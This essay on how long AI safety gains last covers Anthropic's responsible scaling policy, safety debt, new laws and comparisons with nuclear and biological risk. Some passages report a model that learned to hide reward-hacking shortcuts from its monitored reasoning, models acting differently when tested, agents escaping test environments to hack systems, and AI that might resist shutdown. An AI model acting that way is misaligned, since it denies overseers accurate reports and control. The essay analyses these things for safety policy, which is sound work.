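Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers check this text for signs of cheating, often with the help of another model. The check works as a barrier only while the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

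In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run that damaged this barrier. Developers train a model partly by rewarding some behaviour and penalising the rest. Google penalised shortcuts, which are ways of getting credit for a task without doing it properly, but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning too. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them, and training can reinforce either.

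After the accident, the number of shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If these are shares of all its shortcuts, they are also the shares that someone reading the model's reasoning would have missed. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts it mentioned would have concluded that the model had become much more honest.

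Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Every team that trains a model has to follow that rule, including teams working on unrelated problems. Google could measure the damage only because it had a way to detect shortcuts that the reasoning left out. A company that relied on the reasoning alone would have had no warning.

### Safety debt

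A developer can keep a safeguard in good order and still lack evidence that it works on the current model. A test shows how one model behaved on one occasion, so when the developer replaces that model, somebody has to repeat the test or give a reason to think the result still holds. People call the backlog of postponed checks safety debt, by analogy with technical debt, the repairs that programmers put off to save time.

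Suppose a thorough test takes $T$ months and the developer brings out a new model every $M$ months. The developer has finished results for its newest model for a fraction

$$1-\frac{T}{M}$$

of the time, or never if $T$ is at least as long as $M$. With a four-month test and a new model every six months, the results are up to date a third of the time. If new models arrive every four months, each set of results describes a model that the company has just replaced.

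Anthropic (2026) helped run a large laboratory trial to measure how much its models increased the risk from biological weapons. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

Outside reviews have the same delay. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, but was published on 5 November, 113 days later. METR, an independent testing organisation, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's own assessment of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated four days after METR's review.

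Old test results are still useful if the new model is only slightly more capable, so a developer can build in a margin. Anthropic's (2023) safety policy required testers to examine a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as extra computing power. They aimed to set the warning threshold a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. A model just under the threshold could grow fourfold before its next test and still have a margin of $6/4 = 1.5$.

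Anthropic couldn't show that the margin was that large. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish the factor of six, and that it had no method for predicting the margin confidently. It had also finished one round of tests three days late. It then extended the maximum interval between rounds from three months to six so that testers wouldn't have to rush, which probably improved the tests but also let the results get older.

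### Which safety methods carry over

Developers can reuse some of their work on safeguards when they release a new model. A text filter built for an earlier model can screen the new model's answers, although it may miss kinds of answer that the old model never gave. A tool that reads a model's internal activity usually needs more adjustment, because the numbers inside the new model are different. In both cases the engineers still know how to build the tool, and that knowledge can last much longer than any one version.

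How much this helps depends on how quickly the work grows. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has written about the cost of making AI safe, treats that cost as something that changes with a model's capability. Suppose, for illustration, that the total safety work a model needs is $g$ times as great in each generation, while the staff can only do as much new work as they did for the first model. By generation $n$ after the first, the share of the work that old methods must already cover is

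$$k_n = 1-\frac{1}{g^{\,n}}.$$

If the work doubles with each new model, half of it must carry over to the next model, three-quarters to the one after that and seven-eighths to the third. A method that always covers 60% of the work would be enough for one generation and then fall behind.

The staff may not stay the same size, however, because AI can do some of the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues gave AI agents at Anthropic ten measurable faults to reduce in small open models. The faults included deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. If each new model can repair its successor this well, more capable AI could speed up maintenance as well as increase the hazard.

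The agents had the advantage of a score to improve. Many safety problems have no reliable score, so somebody has to judge which ideas are worth trying. Baig, Joren and Benton tested models' ability to do this in *TASTE* (August 2026) by asking them to choose the better proposal in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and the paper's estimate of 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it, so progress in general ability had not improved this kind of judgement.

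Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, has also had mixed results. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team would stop trying to fully explain neural networks, which had proved difficult, and turn to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text was going better. The company already uses monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

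Some methods have clearly improved. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company built an automated system to look for ways around its biological weapons filters. The system was meant to match or beat the combined findings of all the outsiders the company pays to look for such flaws, and it did so in October 2026, almost three months early. Engineers can run a system like this again on each new model, which makes it a better answer to safety debt than a trial that takes a year. The system and the outsiders can still both miss an attack.

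### The promise to pause

Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from its own AI, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. The framework, called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), took effect on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Models of the time were at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and run without human help. Each higher level required stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model's weights.

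Anthropic promised to stop making its models more capable, or to hold back new ones, if its safety procedures fell behind. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. If a model passed the next capability level during training, staff would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic described the commitment as perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

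Nobody outside Anthropic could enforce this. The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The policy also allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was about to cause a catastrophe with AI.

Later versions loosened the company's commitments. From October 2024 the company could lower its safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that level 3 security had to stop. It began using level 3 safeguards the same month.

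### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause, which had lasted 29 months. The policy argues that risk depends on what all the leading developers do. If one of them paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic accepted that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor, one Anthropic executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

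Anthropic had other reasons too. It had expected its thresholds to provide clear warnings that would persuade other companies and governments to act, but in biology its models passed most of the quick tests, and the results were not strong evidence of danger. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards for higher levels alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

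Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have forced it to pay for very expensive safeguards or to stop work.

This promise lapsed because Anthropic expected its models to outgrow the safeguards it could build, at which point the promise would have required a pause. The company could have kept the promise by pausing. Its case for not doing so depends on whether its rivals would be less careful, and on whether a pause by a leading company would have persuaded anyone else to slow down. Nobody can test either claim unless a company pauses.

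### What replaced the promise

Anthropic kept its level 3 safeguards and committed to maintaining or improving them. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as public but not binding. Every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report, which covers its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. Outsiders must review a report if it covers a model that could dramatically speed up research and its public version leaves out important information.

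Anthropic still promises to delay its work if it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over everyone else, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and its own are weaker. The policy doesn't require it to slow down in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic is most worried about.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic was right to be open about changing its policy but broke promises that people had relied on. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who had told a critic of the original policy that its conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, another critic, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but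 that people should still hold the company to account for having made the promise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI companies, says he never believed in the policy.

According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Chris Painter of METR liked the new reports but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect. Without a fixed limit, a company might accept a little more risk each time and never reach a point where it has to stop.

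Williams and Freund's first reaction was also negative, mainly because dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the details. They had always doubted that the company would pause, and the exceptions meant it had never been strictly bound to. They would rather have an honest account of what a company will do than a commitment it won't keep. They also value the Risk Reports because no other leading developer explains its decisions in such a structured way.

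They still have reservations. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and mostly decides what to leave out of its reports. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and some may use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

### After the promise

Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July, was the ninth in less than three years (Anthropic, 2026). One update clarified that Anthropic can still pause whenever it sees fit. Another strengthened outside oversight by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers.

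On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic didn't think Mythos 5.2 had reached the threshold, but it was uncertain. Its old policy had used much the same measure for its highest research threshold, so the situation that its promise to pause was written for may have arrived less than nine months after Anthropic withdrew the promise.

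Anthropic then took some of the steps it was no longer committed to taking. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that chief executive Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Amodei also disclosed a delay in training, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers it infeasible and undesirable to stop AI development altogether, but he calls for legislation to slow it down.

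Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced that the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on improving future models. The delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait per model generation hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach extremely dangerous capabilities once AI starts improving itself, and six waits would add only 12 weeks. A fixed wait does have one advantage over a fixed compute cap: its relative effect grows as progress speeds up. Fourteen days adds about 8% to a six-month generation but nearly half to a one-month generation. However, researchers can keep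 using the previous model while they wait.

A company can therefore be cautious without promising to be, and although a promise doesn't guarantee caution, it gives outsiders more to count on. Anthropic can end its pause on releases whenever it likes without breaking its policy. Mowshowitz has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause, but it is too early to tell whether this one will qualify.

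### From company policies to laws

Parts of the voluntary frameworks are now law. Anthropic says that the principles behind policies like its own helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) sets out the American requirements, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the first state law to require yearly audits. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026) describes the European powers.

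| Law | When it applies | Main requirements or powers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Developers publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
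| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American laws mainly require companies to explain what they are doing. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and it didn't prevent the change. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. SB 53 even allows a large developer to weaken the framework that the law requires, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law has therefore made the duty to publish more durable but left most of the content to the companies.

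State laws of this kind may well stay on the books for a long time, judging by how long other American state policies have lasted. An executive order is easier to undo, because a president can revoke it with a signature, whereas repealing a state law takes a vote of the legislature. In October 2023 President Biden signed an order that required developers to give the government the results of safety tests on their most powerful models. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The order had lasted less than 15 months, about half as long as Anthropic's promise.

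The state laws could still lose their force without being repealed. Congress could pass a federal law that overrides them, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Enforcement also needs steady funding. Illinois will require an audit every year, which builds some maintenance into the law, but the value of an audit depends on the auditor's competence, and few organisations have experience assessing advanced AI.

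Laws that survive are probably in greater danger of being overtaken by technical progress. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ poses systemic risk. Like a compute cap, these thresholds weaken as training becomes more efficient, because a developer could match today's $10^{26}$ models with less compute and California's law would no longer cover the result. The largest companies would probably stay above the thresholds because they keep using more compute, so those escaping the law would mostly be smaller developers that copy them.

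Lawmakers anticipated some of this. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law. In California, a state agency has to review the definitions every year and recommend updates, but these take effect only if the legislature acts on them.

A change in where the danger arises is harder to plan for. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters reported in December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover such testing because it exempts research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the Commission could enforce every rule on the models that companies sell and still have no power over a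 more capable model that is being tested.

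## Is AI an exception among global risks?

Smallpox stopped circulating in 1977 and hasn't come back, while Anthropic's promise to pause lasted 29 months. Contrasts like this suggest that AI may be an exception among global risks. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Gains against nuclear, biological and climate risk mostly last.
2. Advancing capabilities overtake most gains in AI safety.
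3. This difference comes from the nature of AI, and not from the youth of the field.
4. Therefore AI is an exception, and present work on it buys less lasting safety than work on the other risks.

If gains in AI safety are shorter-lived than gains against other global risks only because AI safety is a young field, they should last longer as the field matures.

### Do gains in other fields last?

The record is mixed in all three fields:

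- Nuclear risk: most of the fall in warheads since 1986 has held, but the New START treaty lasted only fifteen years.
- Biological risk: smallpox is still eradicated, but a country that has eliminated measles can lose that gain if vaccination falls.
- Climate risk: carbon dioxide that has turned to rock in Iceland should stay there, but Australia's carbon tax lasted two years.

The gains that lasted came from removing hazards, while those that didn't last, or might not, are barriers that have to be maintained. Most gains in AI safety are also barriers, so they should be compared with barriers in other fields. Some of those barriers, including the Montreal Protocol and many American state policies, have held for decades, but the overall record of barriers is too varied to support the claim that gains in other fields mostly last.

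### How AI safety gains end

Many of the best-documented losses in AI safety are lapses. A wrong setting left Anthropic's filter off for eleven months on some platforms, and a new president revoked his predecessor's order on safety tests. Neither loss required a more capable model. Test results for a model that its developer has since replaced, and legal thresholds that cover less as training becomes more efficient, are better described as overtaken. Anthropic's promise to pause is a mixed case, because it lapsed when the company expected overtaking. Other gains, such as Anthropic's automated search for ways around its filters, carry over to new models.

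Nobody appears to have counted how many gains end in each way, so the claim that most are overtaken is a guess. The proportions affect what people should do about it. Suppose lapse ends safeguards at a steady rate of $\lambda$ a year and overtaking ends them at a rate of $\mu$. The average lifetime of a safeguard is

$$\frac{1}{\lambda+\mu}.$$

If the lapse rate $\lambda$ is 0.1 a year and the overtaking rate $\mu$ is 0.4, the average safeguard lasts two years. Preventing every lapse would raise that to only two and a half years, while preventing all overtaking would raise it to ten. If the two rates were reversed, preventing lapses through better administration would give the larger gain, and AI would look much more like other fields.

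### When nuclear safety was young

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several study the first years of the nuclear age, when attempts to control the technology mostly failed. Before anyone had built a bomb, the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to keep research on nuclear fission secret, with at best limited success. Soviet spies then penetrated the Manhattan Project. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it, seeing it as a way to preserve American dominance.

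In 1955, ten years after Hiroshima, efforts to reduce nuclear risk had produced few lasting gains. The IAEA was founded in 1957, the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and the number of warheads kept rising until 1986. ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought modern AI to the public, came out in late 2022. One would expect a poor record after four years even if AI were no different from other global risks.

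But a field needs more than time to mature. Hatz describes an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons spreading. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers see a shared benefit in restraint. The world also had to get through four decades of growing nuclear arsenals first, and it was lucky to do so.

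Comparing successive generations of models could show whether AI is an exception because the field is young or because it differs from other risks in a deeper way. If the field's youth is the reason, more safety methods should carry over with each new generation, and attackers should take longer to defeat each new safeguard. The evidence so far is mixed. Prompt injection attacks have become less successful, but some newer models were no better than older ones at judging safety research.

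Another approach is to look at the properties that supposedly make AI different and ask whether other hazards share them.

### Fast growth

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Growth was faster in 2023, at about sixfold in a year, according to Epoch AI. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. The capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, has grown faster than chip sales, rising 4.6-fold in a year according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

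Chips are not the hazard itself, and much of this capacity will go to harmless work. But growth in use can strain a barrier even if the models don't become more dangerous. Suppose a company reviews 10% of its agents' work, and the amount of work grows 4.6-fold a year. If its review capacity doubles each year, it will review about 4% of the work after one year and 2% after two.

Nuclear weapons also became more powerful quickly at first. In 1954 the United States tested a bomb about 600 times as powerful as the largest of 1945. The table compares this growth with other rates, using Carlson's figures for DNA prices.

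| What grew | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to run AI agents | One recent year | 4.6-fold |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Power of the largest nuclear explosion | 1945–1954 | 2-fold |
| Length of gene a dollar buys | 2006–2016 | 1.4-fold |
| Carbon dioxide in the air | Recent years | 0.6% |

These quantities are too different to compare closely, but they show that rapid growth has happened before. In the nuclear case it didn't last, and nobody has tested a bigger bomb than the one the Soviet Union tested in 1961. The physicist Edward Teller had wanted to design one some 200 times more powerful, but there was little military use for it. DNA prices also seem to have stopped falling quickly.

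In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) say that AI differs from nuclear weapons partly because its advantages don't plateau. If they are right, AI safeguards will keep facing growth that other fields faced only for a time. But this is a forecast, and a shortage of money or electricity could prove it wrong. For now, fast growth is a good reason to expect AI barriers to be overtaken more often than most.

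### Perfect copies

A model's weights can spread at almost no cost and without loss of quality. Hatz cites Sastry and colleagues, who find no direct nuclear parallel for the release of weights. Klyman and Piliero make a similar contrast, noting that a country that helps another build nuclear weapons has to move reactors, fuel, centrifuges or scientists across borders, which intelligence agencies can notice fairly easily.

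Biology is a closer match to AI, because viruses copy themselves and anyone can download the smallpox genome. But making the virus from its genome still takes a laboratory and a lot of tacit skill, whereas running a model from its weights takes only enough chips. The need for tacit knowledge therefore causes much less delay in AI once a dangerous model exists.

Ordinary malicious software shares this property, so AI safety researchers may have more to learn from computer security than from nuclear history. For example, a repair can help attackers, because software companies often publish the details of a fix before it has reached every user. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used such fixes to identify the flaws they repaired. In an offline test, it broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser,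 for about $1,000 each and without human help. The researchers couldn't repeat this with Chrome, though they think a stronger model or better instructions might succeed.

Copying also helps defenders. A software company can send a fix to hundreds of millions of computers in days, while health workers have to vaccinate people one at a time. Some AI barriers are therefore quicker to repair than barriers in other fields, provided the developer still controls the model.

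### Commercial demand

Governments built the first nuclear weapons, but companies build most AI. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. Every large customer gives a developer another reason to continue building AI, and competition makes stopping expensive.

The same is true of fossil fuels, which companies have sold for much longer. But people who buy coal want energy and would often accept it from another source. With AI, the ability customers pay for may be the dangerous one. Klyman and Piliero give the example of a system that helps scientists make new drugs and could also help a terrorist make nerve agents. They think the peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology are easier to separate, because a country can run a power station without enriching uranium to weapons grade. The United States has nuclear energy agreements with nearly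 50 countries that aim to keep these uses apart.

Antibiotics resemble AI more closely in this respect. Patients want them because they kill bacteria, but killing bacteria also gives resistant strains an advantage. An antibiotic without this effect would be useless, so doctors have to limit how people use the drugs, and researchers have to keep looking for new ones.

Customers also pay for some safety work. Companies don't want to buy AI agents that delete their files, so developers have a commercial reason to prevent this. They have less commercial reason to prevent a rare catastrophe, because most of the victims wouldn't be customers. The barriers that customers pay for may therefore last, while barriers against the worst outcomes depend more on laws and developers' goodwill.

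### Hazards that get around their barriers

In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, the former British defence secretary Des Browne calls a nuclear weapon "an instrument rather than an agent". It can't improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down. Browne expects superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, to be able to do all three. If he is right, developers will have to maintain barriers against a system that looks for ways around them.

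People disagree about whether AI is an exception among global risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) divides opinion into three camps. One thinks AI is overhyped, another sees it as a powerful but normal technology, and the third thinks it may become an autonomous power. Their most basic disagreement is about whether AI itself could become an actor, with motives its developers didn't choose. Only the third camp thinks it could.

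There is already some evidence of a milder problem. According to the Federation of American Scientists, some models behave differently when they are being tested. A safeguard could therefore look effective until the developer releases the model, whether or not the model has anything like a motive.

Pathogens and the insects that carry them can evolve to get around barriers without any planning. Influenza changes so quickly that manufacturers have to update the vaccine every year. In the 1950s and 1960s, health workers sprayed houses with the insecticide DDT to control malaria, and mosquitoes in many countries became resistant. But some barriers last, and some measles vaccines still in use come from a virus sample taken in 1954. The measles virus mutates too, but it seems unable to change the parts that the immune system recognises without losing its ability to infect people.

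A barrier lasts longer if it relies on something that the hazard can't easily change. A filter that matches the wording of known attacks will probably need updating as often as a flu vaccine. A rule that a valve can be opened only by hand and by two people would hold up better, because a more capable model would still have to persuade both of them.

States that cheat on treaties also plan how to avoid detection. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge programme to make them. Iraq hid much of its nuclear programme from the IAEA until after the Gulf War of 1991. In response, the agency's members approved stronger inspection powers in 1997, which let inspectors catch up. Iraq was under unusually close supervision during those six years, and an AI developer may replace its model several times in that much time.

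An AI that evaded its barriers would plan like a cheating state and copy itself like a virus. A cheating government has to trust its officials, any of whom might tell inspectors. Copies of a model are likely to share the same faults, so a trick that fools one test might work wherever developers rely on that test. But if researchers catch one copy cheating, they learn something about all the others.

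### An unusual combination

The table shows how far other hazards share these four properties.

| Property | Nuclear weapons | Pathogens | Carbon dioxide | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows quickly | In the early years | During outbreaks | No | Yes |
| Is easy to copy | No | Yes, once it infects people | No | Yes, once someone has the weights |
| Has strong commercial demand | No, though reactors do | Very little | No, though fossil fuels do | Yes |
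| Can get around barriers | Only through its owners | By evolving | No | To some extent, and perhaps much more later |

None of the four properties is completely new, but AI is the only hazard in the table that has them all. They also reinforce one another. Customers pay for faster growth, and copying lets each new ability spread before people have adapted to the last one. This is a reasonable argument that AI differs from the other hazards in more than its age. The argument would be weaker if growth slowed or if AI never became an actor in its own right.

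The answer also depends on the type of AI system. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) suggests that nuclear governance may be a suitable model for dangerous AI that requires a lot of resources and has physical parts inspectors can monitor. He suggests the rules on genetic engineering as a better model for dangerous AI that is easy to obtain. An AI capability can move from the first group to the second. If only three companies can train a certain kind of model, governments can monitor their data centres, but that barrier is much less effective once an open-weight model can do the same things.

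Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, object that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Hatz thinks the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI. Klyman and Piliero draw one such lesson about durability, which is that governments can sometimes limit how people use a technology they can't contain. For example, the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union restricts how close their warships may come to each other, whatever their type, so new ships didn't make it obsolete.

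Similarly, rules about how AI is used could be less likely to become outdated as the technology changes. A law against impersonating voters would apply to any model, however its developer trained it. But misuse of an AI model may leave no sign, whereas a warship is easy to see, so such a rule might stay relevant for decades and still be poorly enforced.

### Could AI make safety more lasting?

The opposite argument is that AI is the exception because reductions in AI risk could last longest. This argument relies on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. Well-aligned and very capable AI could help detect new diseases, design vaccines, check that governments keep their treaties and find flaws in dangerous technology before anyone uses it. It might reduce every later risk, including the risk from other AI, whereas a vaccine protects against one disease. Carl Shulman's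 case for a short dangerous era relies partly on AI of this kind.

AI might also deal with the main weakness of barriers, which is that people stop maintaining them. Staff retire and governments lose interest, but software can run the same inspection every hour for a century if somebody keeps the computers working. Skills stored in a model also wouldn't disappear with one generation of experts, because the model can be copied.

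In Thorstad's simple model, if extinction risk is 20% a century, the expected future is worth four centuries like this one. If aligned AI permanently lowered the risk to 1%, the expected future would be worth 99 such centuries. Raising the chance of that outcome by one percentage point would therefore add about 0.95 centuries of value, nearly twice as much as halving the risk for this century alone.

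Almost all of this value depends on the reduction in risk being permanent. If the risk returned to 20% after ten centuries, the future would be worth about 13 centuries instead of 99, and the extra percentage point would be worth only about 0.09 centuries. The argument assumes that alignment produces lasting safety, so it can't be used as evidence for this.

Alignment may need continual upkeep. Developers have to align each new model, and Klyman and Piliero note that people can cheaply remove common safeguards by training a model on dangerous examples. Suppose each generation of AI has a 99% chance of producing a safe successor, and nobody can repair a failure. The chance that 100 generations in a row are safe is

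$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%.$$

If people or other AI systems catch and repair nine in ten failures, the figure rises to about 90%. Even a very reliable alignment method would benefit greatly from a barrier that catches its failures.

The number of developers matters too. If ten developers each have a 0.1% chance of a disaster every year, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1% a year. With 100 developers it is about 9.5%. Aligning the leading model doesn't protect people from the others unless the leading model, or somebody using it, can stop them.

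Advanced AI could in principle do all this maintenance itself. But a system stable enough to protect people for a thousand years could also preserve a mistake for that long. People would want to be able to correct it, and whatever lets them correct it could also let someone misuse it. So alignment might produce the most lasting reduction in risk that anyone has achieved, or it could be another barrier that people have to maintain.

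### How durable is resilience?

If barriers around AI models keep failing, people can also build resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risk today and think it should become central. They regard alignment as only one part of a broad set of defences, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

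They also think AI's effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast its abilities improve. This could give defenders extra time, since a hazard that grows quickly in the laboratory may spread more slowly through society. But criminals don't face the same delay, because they can attack a hospital without reorganising it. Some organisations are also adopting AI faster than they can make it safe. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, argue that this is happening in critical infrastructure in the United States.

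In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI incidents to become a normal part of life. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complicated systems whose parts depend closely on one another. If Perrow is right, even well-maintained barriers will sometimes fail. Jackson also cites a survey of companies already using AI, in which only one in five said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

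Resilience has an advantage over a model's own safeguards because it doesn't depend on which model causes the harm. A hospital that can work on paper for a week has some protection against power cuts and any attack on its computers, including attacks by models that don't exist yet. The hospital doesn't need developers to cooperate, and it doesn't have to repeat its preparations whenever they release a new model.

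But resilience needs upkeep, and people find it hard to keep paying for something they rarely use. In the early 1960s the American government stocked public fallout shelters with food and medicine, then stopped replacing the supplies. The hospital also has to keep its paper forms and train new nurses to use them.

AI could erode tacit knowledge by taking over routine work. If a power company lets AI run its grid for twenty years, the engineers who knew how to run it by hand may retire without teaching anyone else. The company would then lose that knowledge, as would a country that stopped designing nuclear weapons. Regular practice could prevent this, though it would take some of the time AI was meant to save.

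Jackson suggests that companies and governments might keep up the effort because their net gain from AI is its benefits minus the damage it causes. Suppose one country gains $100 billion a year from AI but loses $40 billion to accidents and attacks, while a more cautious country gains $80 billion and loses $10 billion. The cautious country is $10 billion a year ahead. If governments see resilience as a way to compete, it may last longer than measures they see only as a cost.

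Resilience can't replace prevention, because it can help people recover from a week without computers but not from extinction. It also might not help much against AI that worked to stop the recovery. The Federation of American Scientists includes resilience in its recommendations but warns that it shouldn't excuse risks that people could have prevented.

### Short-lived gains in dangerous years

Even if AI safety gains are unusually short-lived, it doesn't follow that people should work on something else. The value of a gain depends on how much danger there is while it lasts. Suppose the probability of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year for the next five years and 0.02% a year for the fifty years after that. Adding up the yearly reductions gives:

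- Halving the risk for the next five years avoids $5 \times 0.5 = 2.5$ percentage points.
- Halving it for the following fifty years avoids $50 \times 0.01 = 0.5$ percentage points.

The short gain is worth five times as much as the long one, although it lasts a tenth as long. If the risk were the same every year, the long gain would be worth ten times as much. The case for work with short-lived effects is therefore strongest if a short dangerous period lies ahead.

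The time and work needed to put a safeguard in place also matter. A filter that lasts two years may be well worth building if it takes three engineers a month, while a treaty that would last fifty years may take twenty years to negotiate. A temporary safeguard can also protect people while they work on a longer-lasting one.

However, nobody knows which years will be the most dangerous. If the danger peaks in eight years, a filter that works for two will have stopped working long before then. It will still have been useful if what its builders learned helps them make the filter needed at the peak.
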